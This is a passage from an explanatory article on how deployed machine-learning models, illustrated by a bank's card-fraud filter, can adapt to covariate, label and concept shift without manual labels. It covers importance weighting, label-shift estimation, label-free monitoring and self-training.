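# Adapting machine learning models to distribution shift after deployment without manual annotation

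## What changes after deployment and where new labels can come from

A supervised machine learning model learns from examples that pair an input, x, with the correct answer, or label, y. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. When the model then predicts labels for new inputs, it relies on the assumption that those inputs and their labels follow the same statistical pattern as the training examples. This assumption often fails after deployment. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts electricity demand from past temperature, humidity and time of use, and becomes less accurate as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Engineers can often restore accuracy by retraining the model on fresh labelled examples, but for many tasks labelling by hand is too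 slow or too expensive. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to keep deployed models up to date without hand-labelling the new data.

A bank's card-fraud filter shows most of the difficulties. For each payment, the input x includes the amount, the merchant, the country and the cardholder's recent spending, and the label y is either "fraud" or "legitimate". The bank trains the filter on past payments with known labels, and this version, before any adaptation, is the *source model*. The filter then gives every new payment a score, its estimate of the probability of fraud. The bank usually approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the doubtful ones to an analyst (Deng, 2026, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*).

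### Three kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of payment and label. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the mix of payments, P(y | x) is the probability that a payment with given features is fraudulent, P(y) is the overall fraud rate, and P(x | y) describes what fraudulent and legitimate payments each look like. A *distribution shift* is a difference in P(x, y) between training and deployment. Researchers name each kind of shift after the factor that changes.

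In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the bank signs up thousands of students, who make many small online payments late at night. The mix of payments changes, but a payment with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as it was before.

In *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a criminal group buys a large batch of stolen card numbers and uses them in the usual ways, so fraud rises from 2 to 4 in every 1,000 payments, but the fraudulent payments look the same as before.

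In *concept shift*, also called concept drift, the relation between input and label changes. For example, fraudsters notice that the filter blocks large purchases of electronics and switch to small purchases of gift cards. A small gift-card payment that used to be almost certainly legitimate is now often fraud, although the payment itself is no different.

These three cases call for different remedies, because they differ in what they do to the best decision boundary. If the bank blocks every payment whose probability of fraud exceeds some threshold, the boundary runs through the payments that sit exactly at the threshold, and it can move only if P(y | x) changes. Concept shift can therefore move it and covariate shift cannot. Label shift can move it too, which is easier to miss. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fraud for a payment are

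P(fraud | x) / P(legitimate | x) = [P(x | fraud) / P(x | legitimate)] × [P(fraud) / P(legitimate)]

Label shift changes the ratio of fraudulent to legitimate payments but not the ratio P(x | fraud) / P(x | legitimate), so every payment's odds of being fraud change by the same factor. When fraud doubles from 2 to 4 in 1,000, that factor is about 2. A payment that had a 40% probability of fraud before the shift had odds of 2 to 3, which become 4 to 3, or a probability of 57%. A bank that blocks payments above 50% should now block this one, though it would have been right to let it through before the shift.

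Tamang and colleagues define concept shift as any change in P(y | x), whether or not P(x) also changes, whereas *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) requires P(x) to stay fixed. Under the broader definition, label shift would be a type of concept shift. Keeping the two separate is more useful because a single correction for the new fraud rate fixes label shift, while after concept shift the filter has to relearn which payments are suspicious.

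Covariate shift would not harm a perfect filter, but real filters make more errors on some inputs than on others. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes zoom-in drift, in which the data concentrate in a region that had few training examples, so the model has learned the boundary there only roughly. If a filter misclassifies 1% of domestic payments and 10% of foreign ones, and 1% of payments are foreign, its overall error is about 1.1%. If the bank then takes over a travel-card business and the foreign share grows to 30%, the error rises to 3.7%, although neither the filter nor the true boundary has changed. The paper also describes expansionary drift, in which the model receives kinds of input it has never seen, such as a new way of paying. In both cases retraining helps even though the best boundary for the old payments has not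 moved.

Real shifts are seldom of a single type. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) splits the IEEE-CIS fraud data set into a training period, made up of the earliest 60% of transactions, and four consecutive later windows of 59,054 transactions each. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 input features had a significantly different distribution in each later window. The fraud rates in the four windows were 4.32%, 3.49%, 3.13% and 3.75%. Ozechi also tested for concept shift in two ways and detected none. A fraud classifier from the training period ranked later payments about as well as earlier ones, and adding the fraud label did not help another classifier tell old payments from new. These results are weaker evidence against concept shift than they may seem, because fewer than one payment in twenty was fraudulent, so the label could add little to the comparison in any case,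 and a measure of ranking does not respond to a changed fraud rate.

The changing fraud rate does not establish label shift either. If risky kinds of payment become more common, the overall rate rises because of covariate shift, even though P(y | x) is constant. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that shifts in practice often combine changes in the inputs and in the class frequencies.

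Detection performance fell as Ozechi's data shifted, whatever the exact make-up of the shift. An anomaly detector, which looks for unusual payments and uses no labels, went from an F1 score of 0.27 to 0.20 by the last window (F1 combines the share of flagged payments that are fraud with the share of fraud that the detector flags). Detectors trained on the later windows did somewhat better, but the best reached only 0.22 in the last window. Rarer fraud lowers F1 by itself and may explain some of the fall, though the scores did not recover when the fraud rate partly did at the end.

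### How shifts unfold over time

Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. Cossu and colleagues distinguish four patterns, and *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives fraud examples of all four. A *sudden* shift happens at once, as when a policy change brings a wave of new fraud tactics overnight. In a *gradual* shift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while, as when some fraudsters still buy electronics while a growing share buy gift cards. An *incremental* shift passes through many small intermediate steps. A *recurring* shift brings back an earlier pattern, such as the fraud that peaks around Black Friday every year.

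The tempo of a shift affects how useful old data is. After a sudden concept shift, examples from the week before can teach the filter the wrong patterns. After a recurring one, last November's examples may be the best available, and a bank that has deleted them must train its filter on the same patterns again. Cossu and colleagues distinguish a research tradition that adapts quickly and forgets freely from one that protects old knowledge and assumes that new data will not contradict it. A fraud filter needs some quick adaptation and some protection of old knowledge.

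Most of this vocabulary is at least a decade old. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) traces it to a 2009 treatment of dataset shift by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, a 2012 taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, and a 2014 survey of concept drift by Gama and colleagues. Lu and colleagues reviewed more than 130 methods in 2019. More recently, Cabrera Martin and colleagues covered over 100 studies, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and Niu and colleagues covered models that improve while in use in September 2026.

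Much of the older work assumes that true labels arrive almost immediately. In the standard test for a model on a data stream, as Cossu and colleagues describe it, the model predicts a label and then receives the true one before the next input arrives. Banks don't get labels that quickly. Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express make the same criticism of drift detection research in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025).

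### The retraining loop

A bank runs its filter in a cycle. The filter *predicts* a score for each payment, and the bank *collects* the payments with their times and scores. The bank then *labels* some of them, which is the step that causes the trouble. It *updates* the filter on the newly labelled payments, often mixing in older ones so that the filter does not lose what it learned earlier. Staff *check* the updated filter against the one in service and *release* it if it does better.

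*A Cyber Manufacturing IoT System for Adaptive Machine Learning Model Deployment* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of this kind built for a workshop with 3D printers and machine tools. The software labels sensor data automatically, counts the labelled samples, and schedules training for off-peak hours once there are enough. It records each version of the data and the model. A user still approves the training and decides whether the retrained model goes into service.

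Some alarms should not start the loop. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a shift in the inputs can come from a changed population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. If an update makes the payment system send amounts in cents instead of euros, the filter will receive values a hundred times too large. The bank should fix the software, because a filter retrained on the faulty amounts would go wrong again once the software was fixed.

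Labelling involves both choosing which samples from the stream to label and producing the labels, as Ren, Yen and Li (2024) observe in *Self-Labeling in Multivariate Causality and Quantification for Adaptive Machine Learning*. The choice matters a great deal for rare events. A public card-fraud data set that appears in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) has a fraud rate of 0.173%, so a bank checking payments at random would have to check about 58,000 to find 100 frauds. Ren, Yen and Li estimate that a hand label costs about $0.104, based on the rates of an Amazon labelling service, which would bring the total to about $6,000. But that price is for simple marking tasks. A fraud analyst has to read the account history and perhaps telephone the cardholder. At five minutes a payment, the job would take one person more than two years of full-time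 work, by which time the fraudsters would have changed their methods.

Banks check suspicious payments first, which saves time but gives them an unrepresentative sample. Random checks are still valuable, but Deng notes that checking payments that would otherwise go through automatically takes analysts' time away from doubtful ones. In Deng's simulations on financial-crime data, banks that made few random checks took longer to gather enough evidence to automate decisions, while heavy checking eventually increased the total workload.

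The unlabelled payments are plentiful and free. The bank can use them to detect a change in P(x), but not a change in P(y | x) without some further assumption, so it needs labels from somewhere.

### Three sources of labels

New labels can come from the model's own predictions. If the filter gives a payment a 99% probability of fraud, the bank can label it as fraud and train on it. Researchers call this label a *pseudo-label*. The main assumption is that the source model is still right about most of the new payments on which it is confident. This is plausible for the students who shop late at night, whose payments are unfamiliar as a group but individually much like those of other customers.

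Another source is the outcome, which the bank may learn by waiting. When a cardholder disputes a strange payment on the statement, the dispute labels that payment without extra work from analysts. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), true fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, and in consumer credit the wait is 12 to 36 months. The main assumption is that payments have not changed much during this *label delay*, so that what was true of payments in March is still true in June.

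The remaining source of labels is domain knowledge. If someone uses the same physical card in a shop in Lisbon and an hour later in one in Tokyo, at least one of the payments is almost certainly fraudulent, and a rule based on this can label payments automatically. Physical laws, additional sensors and known causes and effects can also provide labels. The main assumption is that the knowledge stays true while the data shift. The card rule still holds if fraudsters change their shopping habits, but it doesn't detect fraud by criminals who use stolen card numbers only online.

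The three label sources treat the gift-card scam differently. The source model learned that small gift-card purchases are legitimate, so its pseudo-labels will repeat this mistake, probably with high confidence. Disputes will provide correct labels some months into the scam. The travel rule will flag the gift-card purchases that involve a cloned card and leave the rest unlabeled.

Ren, Yen and Li divide the field into pseudo-labels, delayed labels and learning from domain knowledge. They also propose a method of the third kind, *causal self-labelling*, and compare it with pseudo-label methods in their own simulation. The method uses a known causal relation in which the effect is easier to recognise than the cause. A detector identifies the effect, a second model estimates how much earlier the cause occurred, and the system labels the sensor data from that earlier moment with the effect. Ren,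 Yen and Li assume that the causal relation and its time lag change less than the relation the main model has to learn.

Niu and colleagues group some of the same methods by the signal that drives the update: the model's confidence, its consistency across altered copies of an input, its ability to reconstruct an input, its pseudo-labels, or external feedback. The three-way division is more convenient for deciding where labels will come from, though its categories overlap. Causal self-labelling, for example, also has to wait for an outcome, just as the bank waits for a dispute. But a dispute identifies the payment it concerns, whereas an effect detected by a sensor does not come with the time of its cause, so the system has to work that out.

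## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

Unlabelled payments alone cannot reveal a change in P(y | x). Two worlds could have exactly the same payments, down to the amounts, merchants and times, but different rates of fraud. In the first, 1% of large purchases are fraudulent, as in the filter's training data. In the second, a criminal group has started making large purchases, and 30% of large purchases are fraudulent. The bank's records, which consist of the old labelled payments and the new unlabelled ones, are the same in both worlds, so any procedure it runs on them produces the same filter. If the bank blocks payments with more than a 10% probability of fraud, it should approve the large purchases in the first world and block them in the second, but it cannot find out which world it is in.

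More unlabelled inputs cannot reveal how the labels arise unless some assumption links the old distribution to the new one. Another million unlabelled payments would let the bank estimate P(x) more precisely, but P(x) is the same in both worlds. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a result of this form for prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the true one with a chosen probability.

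### Impossibility results

The two worlds differ by a concept shift, so one might hope that ruling out concept shift would solve the problem. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed that it does not. In their setting, a learning algorithm receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the deployment distribution. It has to output a classifier that does nearly as well in deployment as the best one in some fixed class H. They examined three conditions:

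- Covariate shift: P(y | x) is the same in training and deployment.
- Similar inputs: the two input distributions put nearly the same probability on every region where two classifiers in H could disagree. The distance d measures the largest gap.
- A good joint classifier: some single classifier in H has a low error in training and in deployment. The quantity λ is the smallest achievable sum of the two errors.

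Earlier work had shown that the second and third conditions together are enough, because a classifier's error can then change by at most λ + d between training and deployment. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two is not enough. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling of the inputs satisfies both conditions and, with probability at least one half, leaves the algorithm wrong on at least half of the deployment inputs.

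Their proof for the case of similar inputs can be illustrated with payments. Suppose the filter uses only the amount, every old payment was for an odd number of cents, and all were legitimate. Every new payment is for an even number of cents. A filter that separates payments at some threshold amount can barely distinguish old from new, so d is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no amount occurs in both periods and so no amount's probability of fraud has changed. But the new payments could all be legitimate or all be fraudulent. Any filter's error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of the rates must be 50% or more.

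Expecting payments of €40.01 and €40.02 to have the same label requires a further assumption, that labels vary smoothly with the input. Ben-David and Urner proved in 2012 that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains, their first theorem holds even when every deployment input is at least half as likely in training and a single labelled example from deployment would be enough to identify a perfect classifier. Their second theorem gives a similar bound even when labels vary smoothly. In some settings, however, most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled deployment inputs, while the labelled sample stays at its usual size. Ben-David and Urner therefore conclude in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that unlabelled data provably helps.

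### Re-weighting old examples under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the bank can work out how a filter will perform on new payments by counting its old labelled payments differently. Write ℓ(x, y) for the loss on a payment, which is 1 if the filter gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The expected loss on new payments is

Σ P_new(x) P(y | x) ℓ(x, y) = Σ P_old(x) P(y | x) × w(x) × ℓ(x, y), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

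The right-hand side is an average over old payments, for which the bank has labels, with each payment counted in proportion to its *importance weight* w(x). For the bank whose share of foreign payments grew from 1% to 30%, each old foreign payment gets a weight of 30/1 = 30, and each domestic one a weight of 70/99, or about 0.71. If the filter misclassified 1% of domestic and 10% of foreign payments, its error on the new mix is 0.99 × 0.71 × 1% + 0.01 × 30 × 10% = 3.7%. The bank can also retrain the filter with these weights, so that errors on foreign payments count for more.

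With hundreds of features, the bank cannot estimate P_old(x) and P_new(x) by counting payments. It can instead train a second classifier to tell old payments from new ones, a common solution that *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes. If the two samples are the same size, the odds that a payment is new equal its weight. For example, if 100 of 10,000 old payments and 3,000 of 10,000 new payments are foreign, the odds that a foreign payment is new are 30 to 1.

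Large weights make the estimate noisy. In a labelled sample of 10,000 old payments, the 100 foreign ones now carry 30% of the total weight. The weighted sample is about as informative as 1,050 unweighted payments, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Ben-David and colleagues likewise criticized weighting methods in general for needing very large samples to keep the variance down.

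Importance weighting fails entirely where the old data have no examples. If customers start to pay in a new way, P_old(x) is zero for those payments, so the weight is undefined, and re-weighting cannot supply labels that the bank never had. The method therefore needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in deployment also occurred in training.

Re-weighting also needs P(y | x) to stay the same, which unlabelled inputs cannot confirm. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two cases with the same training data and the same deployment inputs. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier must predict 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. In training, every input has the label 1 except those in a narrow strip near the top, which have the label 0. The deployment inputs all lie above this strip. Ordinary training puts the cutoff just below the strip and so predicts 0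 for all the deployment inputs, while training on the re-weighted sample predicts 1. Re-weighting therefore cuts the error from 100% to zero if the deployment labels are still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they have changed to 0.

Faulty data can also make importance weighting inaccurate. Leest and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. When they changed the mix of users so that more were inactive, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01 on average, whereas assuming no change was off by 0.12. They then simulated a failed database join by setting activity to zero for a random half of users. Importance weighting was now off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. Most of the users set to zero were still listening, but the method treated them like the truly inactive users of the past,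 many of whom had left.

### Estimating class shares under label shift

Label shift allows a different shortcut. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, as measured on labelled data in which half the cases were positive. It now flags 34% of new inputs. If positive and negative cases still look as they did, the classifier will still flag 90% of one and 20% of the other, because its output depends only on the input. Only the proportions can have changed. If π is the new share of positives, then

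0.34 = 0.90 π + 0.20 (1 − π), so π = (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20

The true share of positives is 20%, below the 34% that the classifier flags, because nearly half of the flagged cases are false alarms. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that the solution converges to the true shares if label shift holds, every class that occurs in deployment also occurred in training, and the confusion matrix is invertible. For two classes, the last condition means that the classifier flags positives and negatives at different rates. The classifier need not be accurate or give correct probabilities.

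A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. Here, dividing by 0.70 magnifies any sampling error in the 34% by a factor of 1.4. If the classifier flagged 25% of positives and 20% of negatives, the factor would be 20. The estimate can also be negative. If the first classifier flagged only 15% of inputs, the formula would give a share of −7%. Lipton and colleagues set such values to zero before retraining. A clearly negative estimate from a large sample is a sign that the label shift assumption does not hold.

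A small change in the false positive rate can greatly distort the estimated share of a rare class. Suppose a fraud filter flags 60% of frauds and 0.1% of legitimate payments, and fraud stays at 0.2% of payments. If legitimate customers change their habits and the filter starts flagging 0.2% of their payments, the formula gives a fraud share of 0.37%. The bank would wrongly conclude that fraud had nearly doubled.

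Once the bank has the new share of positive cases, it can correct individual predictions without retraining the model. Suppose the model gave a case a 0.6 probability of being positive when half of all cases were positive. The odds for that case were 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Now that 20% of cases are positive, the overall odds of a positive case have fallen from 1 to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the odds for this case fall to 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, a probability of about 0.27. This correction needs the original 0.6 to be a calibrated probability, meaning that about 60% of the cases that received it before the shift were positive. Alternatively, the bank can retrain with weights of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 on old positives and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 on old negatives.

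Lipton and colleagues found after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used an estimate similar to the confusion-matrix one in 1966, to compare a screening test with a reference test. Moreo notes that Forman had published the confusion-matrix estimate in 2008 as "adjusted classify and count". Another method, from 2002, guesses the class shares, corrects every prediction for that guess as above, averages the corrected predictions to get a better guess, and repeats until the shares settle. It is a form of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Its inventors thought it more robust than the confusion-matrix estimate, and the error bounds in *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025), which cover data that mildly violate label shift, support this view.

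All these methods use the new inputs only to estimate class shares. Fan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) also train on those inputs in *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture*. They found that mixing old labelled data directly with new unlabelled data biases the classifier, because the mixture's class shares match those of neither period. They therefore re-weight the old data to match the estimated new shares before mixing.

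### The same data, two answers

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift makes the problem solvable, but the two assumptions can imply different errors for the same classifier on the same data, as an example in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) shows. The paper also proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be determined only if the assumptions also determine P(y | x) for that data. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier.

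The classifier that flags 34% of inputs is another such case, because its error has risen if the change is label shift but fallen if it is covariate shift. The original error was 15%, the average of the 10% of positives it missed and the 20% of negatives it flagged. Under label shift, 20% of inputs are now positive, and the error is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%. For covariate shift, suppose for simplicity that the bank knows only whether each input was flagged. In the old data, 82% of flagged cases and 11% of unflagged ones were positive. If those rates still hold, 35% of new cases are positive and the error is 13.5%.

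Knowing what causes what can help in choosing between label shift and covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues follow Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) in linking label shift to problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift to those where the input causes the label. In an epidemic, for example, the symptoms of pneumonia stay the same, but a cough becomes a stronger sign of it. The bank can also partly check for label shift by re-weighting its old payments by the estimated class shares and comparing them with the new ones. If they still differ by more than sampling error would explain, the bank can rule out pure label shift. If they match, label shift may still be wrong, as the two worlds with identical payments show.

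### When the shares and the appearance of classes both change

During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment, patients' ages and the virus itself. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on such mixed shifts. It took 14 data sets of images, text and tables in which the classes already looked somewhat different between training and deployment, and resampled the deployment data to change the class shares by varying amounts. The study trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs of training and deployment data.

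Most adaptation methods beat the unadapted source model when class proportions had changed little or not at all, but most fell below it when the proportions had changed severely. Two corrections recovered much of the lost accuracy. The first balances the classes during training, using true labels for the old data and the model's own predictions for the new. The second estimates the new class proportions and adjusts the final predictions accordingly. Together they often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when the proportions had changed greatly, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when the proportions had not changed. The estimates come from label-shift methods whose assumption these data violate, but they were still accurate enough to be useful.

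No method was best everywhere. On text, the source model itself, with the second correction, was best overall. Deciding when to stop training normally relies on labelled data like those in deployment, which are unavailable in practice. In the benchmark, models stopped by their accuracy on old labelled data were about 2 points less accurate on images, and 8 points less accurate on tables, than models stopped using the true deployment labels.

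### Detecting a shift

A bank may first want to know whether anything has changed. One kind of monitor uses a statistical test to compare recent inputs, such as payments, with older ones. These tests lose power when the inputs have many features, so Lipton and colleagues proposed testing the classifier's outputs instead, which reduces each input to a single number. Under their three conditions, the distribution of outputs changes if and only if the class shares change. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they removed some images of one digit from the training data, and the output test detected the difference more reliably than a leading test on the images themselves.

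An alarm from either test means that the inputs or outputs have changed, but not necessarily that the model performs worse. Ozechi's fraud classifier ranked payments just as well after most of their features had shifted, and Leest and colleagues cite evidence that measures of feature change correlate only weakly with loss of performance. The tests can also miss harmful changes, such as when fraudsters copy ordinary customers' purchases closely enough that P(x) does not change. Taking the absence of an alarm to mean that the model still works therefore assumes that anything that harms the model also changes the inputs or outputs.

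### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The second kind of monitor estimates accuracy from the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label. If these probabilities are calibrated on the new data, average confidence equals accuracy. They seldom are, because neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* to address this. If the model is 90% accurate on held-out labelled data, the method sets the threshold so that 90% of those inputs exceed it in confidence. If only 81% of the new inputs exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 81%. This assumes that the share of inputs above the threshold still matches the share of correct answers on the new data.

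On most of the image and text data sets tested, the estimate was within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. For natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs of the ImageNet categories, the average error was 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 when average confidence was used as the estimate. The method did much worse when the deployment data contained new varieties of a known class, such as dog breeds absent from the training data. On four data sets of this kind, its errors were between 7 and 18 points, though average confidence had errors between 22 and 30.

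Uneven classes cause further trouble because models are usually overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for each predicted class. Over 197 shifts in images of everyday objects and skin lesions, this reduced the average error of thresholded confidence from 4.4 to 3.5 points. But when only the two rarest classes appeared in deployment, class-specific calibration only reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. They also estimated F1 scores, which matter more than accuracy for a bank, since a filter that approves everything is more than 99% accurate. The error of these estimates averaged 14 points, compared with 21 without class-specific calibration.

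Another option is to compare a model's outputs with the class shares in its training data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses this comparison to estimate a radar detector's error rate. As the detector's predicted class shares drifted, most of the estimates stayed within 0.1 of the true error rate, and they were steadier than the detector's average confidence. The comparison is valid only while the true class shares stay close to those in training, so a real increase in targets could look like a failing detector.

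Estimating accuracy is closely related to correcting for label shift. Moreo proved that calibrating a model on new data, estimating the class shares and predicting the accuracy are equivalent problems, in that a perfect solution to one would yield solutions to the other two. He also found that methods designed for one problem often worked well on another. A bank that cannot trust its estimate of the fraud rate should therefore not expect a confidence monitor to make up for it. In the gift-card scam, the filter classifies the purchases as legitimate with high confidence, so its estimated accuracy will stay high while its real accuracy falls.

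### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Some recent methods aim to raise an alarm only when a shift harms the model's performance. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a network whose last layer is a probability distribution over weights, so that they can draw many slightly different versions of the model, all consistent with the training data. On held-out inputs from the training period, they find the version that disagrees most often with the average one and record its disagreement rate, repeating this many times to learn the normal range. In deployment, they raise an alarm if the rate exceeds the top of that range. The idea is that versions which agree on familiar inputs will disagree on inputs where the training data do not determine the answer.

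They tested the method on shifts known to reduce accuracy, keeping false alarms below 10%. On microscope images of lymph nodes from a different hospital, it detected the shift 89% of the time from 10 images, compared with 16% for the test on outputs. With 50 images, the rates were 99% and 87%. On a small heart-disease data set, it detected 69% of shifts from 50 patients, and the results varied widely between runs. They also trained a model to predict deaths within 14 days, using hospital data from before 2018. The model's performance hardly changed in later years, and the method raised few false alarms.

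Disagreement can also be used to bound the error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a critic, a second classifier that must agree with the model on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If the true labels depart from the model's predictions no more than the critic does, the error on new data is at most the old error plus the extra disagreement and an allowance for sampling. *ODD* (2025) refines the bound by accounting for where old and new inputs overlap, and adds a term for the case where the true labelling has changed. That term cannot be measured without new labels. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the loss functions researchers have used to train the critic may not lead it to the greatest disagreement even with unlimited data, in which case the bound can be too low.

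Amoukou and colleagues (2024), reviewed in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, train a second model to predict the first one's errors. The second model learns from old errors, so it can miss new types of fraud for the same reason the filter does. Looking for disagreement between versions of the filter that fit the old data also fails on the gift-card scam, since all of them will have learned that small gift-card purchases are safe.

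A few true labels can correct an error estimate made without them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many synthetic labels, produced by another model, with a small number of true ones. Suppose the synthetic labels imply an error rate of 3% over 100,000 payments. If they also imply 3% on 500 payments that analysts have checked, but the true rate there is 8%, the bank can raise its overall estimate by 5 percentage points. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the error exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. Its limit on false alarms needs no assumption about the type of shift or the quality of the synthetic labels. The method does not guarantee that it will catch a real problem quickly, and with few labels the lower bound may take a long time to rise. If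 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, 500 random checks will find about one fraud.

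## Training on the model's own predictions

Self-training uses the source model's own predictions in place of the missing labels. A bank could run it every night because it doesn't need analysts to label data or have to wait for labels to arrive.

### The self-training loop

One round has four steps:

1. The model predicts class probabilities for every unlabelled input.
2. The procedure drops every input whose highest probability is below a threshold τ, such as 0.95.
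3. It gives each remaining input its most probable class as a pseudo-label.
4. It trains the model on these inputs, often mixed with old labelled ones.

The updated model then makes new predictions and the next round begins. The training step minimises the loss

L = (1/N) Σ 1[max q(x) ≥ τ] × (−log q_ŷ(x))

Here q(x) is the list of class probabilities for input x, ŷ is the most probable class, and N is the number of unlabelled inputs. The term in square brackets is 1 if the model's confidence reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. A payment with a 97% probability of being legitimate adds 0.03 to the sum, and one with 90% adds nothing. According to *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), the idea of training on a model's own predictions goes back at least to 1965.

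Training a model on its own predictions makes it more confident with each step, because the loss reaches zero only when the predicted label's probability reaches 1. The easiest way to raise confidence on many inputs at once is to move the decision boundary away from them, into a region with few inputs.

*Entropy minimisation* is a softer version of the same idea. It has no threshold and no hard label, and minimises the entropy of the model's prediction:

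ℓ(x) = − Σ_j q_j(x) log q_j(x)

With two classes, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 90/10 prediction has 0.33, so minimising entropy again favours confident predictions. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) describes entropy minimisation as pseudo-labelling in which the model that provides the labels changes at every step along with the model that learns from them. If the model instead trained on a frozen copy of its own probabilities, the loss would start at its minimum and the model would not need to change.

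### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number. In the training data, the lower class has a mean of −1 and the upper class has a mean of +1. The classes are equally common, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best boundary is 0, which misclassifies 2.3% of inputs.

Now all inputs move by +0.5, so the means are −0.5 and +1.5 and the best boundary is 0.5. The old boundary at 0 misclassifies 16% of the lower class and almost none of the upper class, so the overall error is 8%. Near it, more inputs lie to the left than to the right, so training for confidence pushes the boundary to the right. It settles in the sparse region around 0.5, and the error returns to 2.3%.

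If the inputs move by +1.5 instead, the class means become +0.5 and +2.5, both above the old boundary, and the model gives the wrong pseudo-label to 84% of the lower class. A confidence threshold of 0.95 makes this worse. The source model is at least 95% confident about inputs above 0.37 or below −0.37, so the threshold keeps 60% of the lower class with the wrong label and only 4% with the right one. More of the inputs near 0 now lie to its right, so training pushes the boundary left, away from the correct value of 1.5. Eventually the model assigns every input to the upper class and misclassifies half of them.

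Some training rules are less prone to this failure. If the classifier's boundary were set halfway between the averages of the two pseudo-labelled groups, it would move to 0.69 after one round and approach 1.5 within a few more, because 16% of the lower class still lay below 0. But if the classes were so narrow that no input fell below 0, this rule would have no inputs pseudo-labelled as the lower class and would fail too.

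### What self-training assumes

The example depends on three assumptions. The first is that the classes form separate clusters, with a sparse region between them where the decision boundary can settle. If fraudsters copy ordinary purchases, that region disappears.

The source model must also label most examples of each class in the new data correctly. For example, a fraud filter that approves every payment is almost always right because fraud is rare, but none of its pseudo-labels are fraud.

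Finally, each cluster must keep its label. This condition is weaker than requiring P(y | x) to stay constant. When the inputs moved by +0.5, the probability that an input at 0.25 belonged to the upper class fell from 88% to 12%, but self-training could still adapt because the whole lower class had moved together. It cannot adapt when the inputs stay in place and their labels flip. In the gift-card scam, for example, each round of self-training makes the filter more confident in its mistake.

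### Shifts that arrive in small steps

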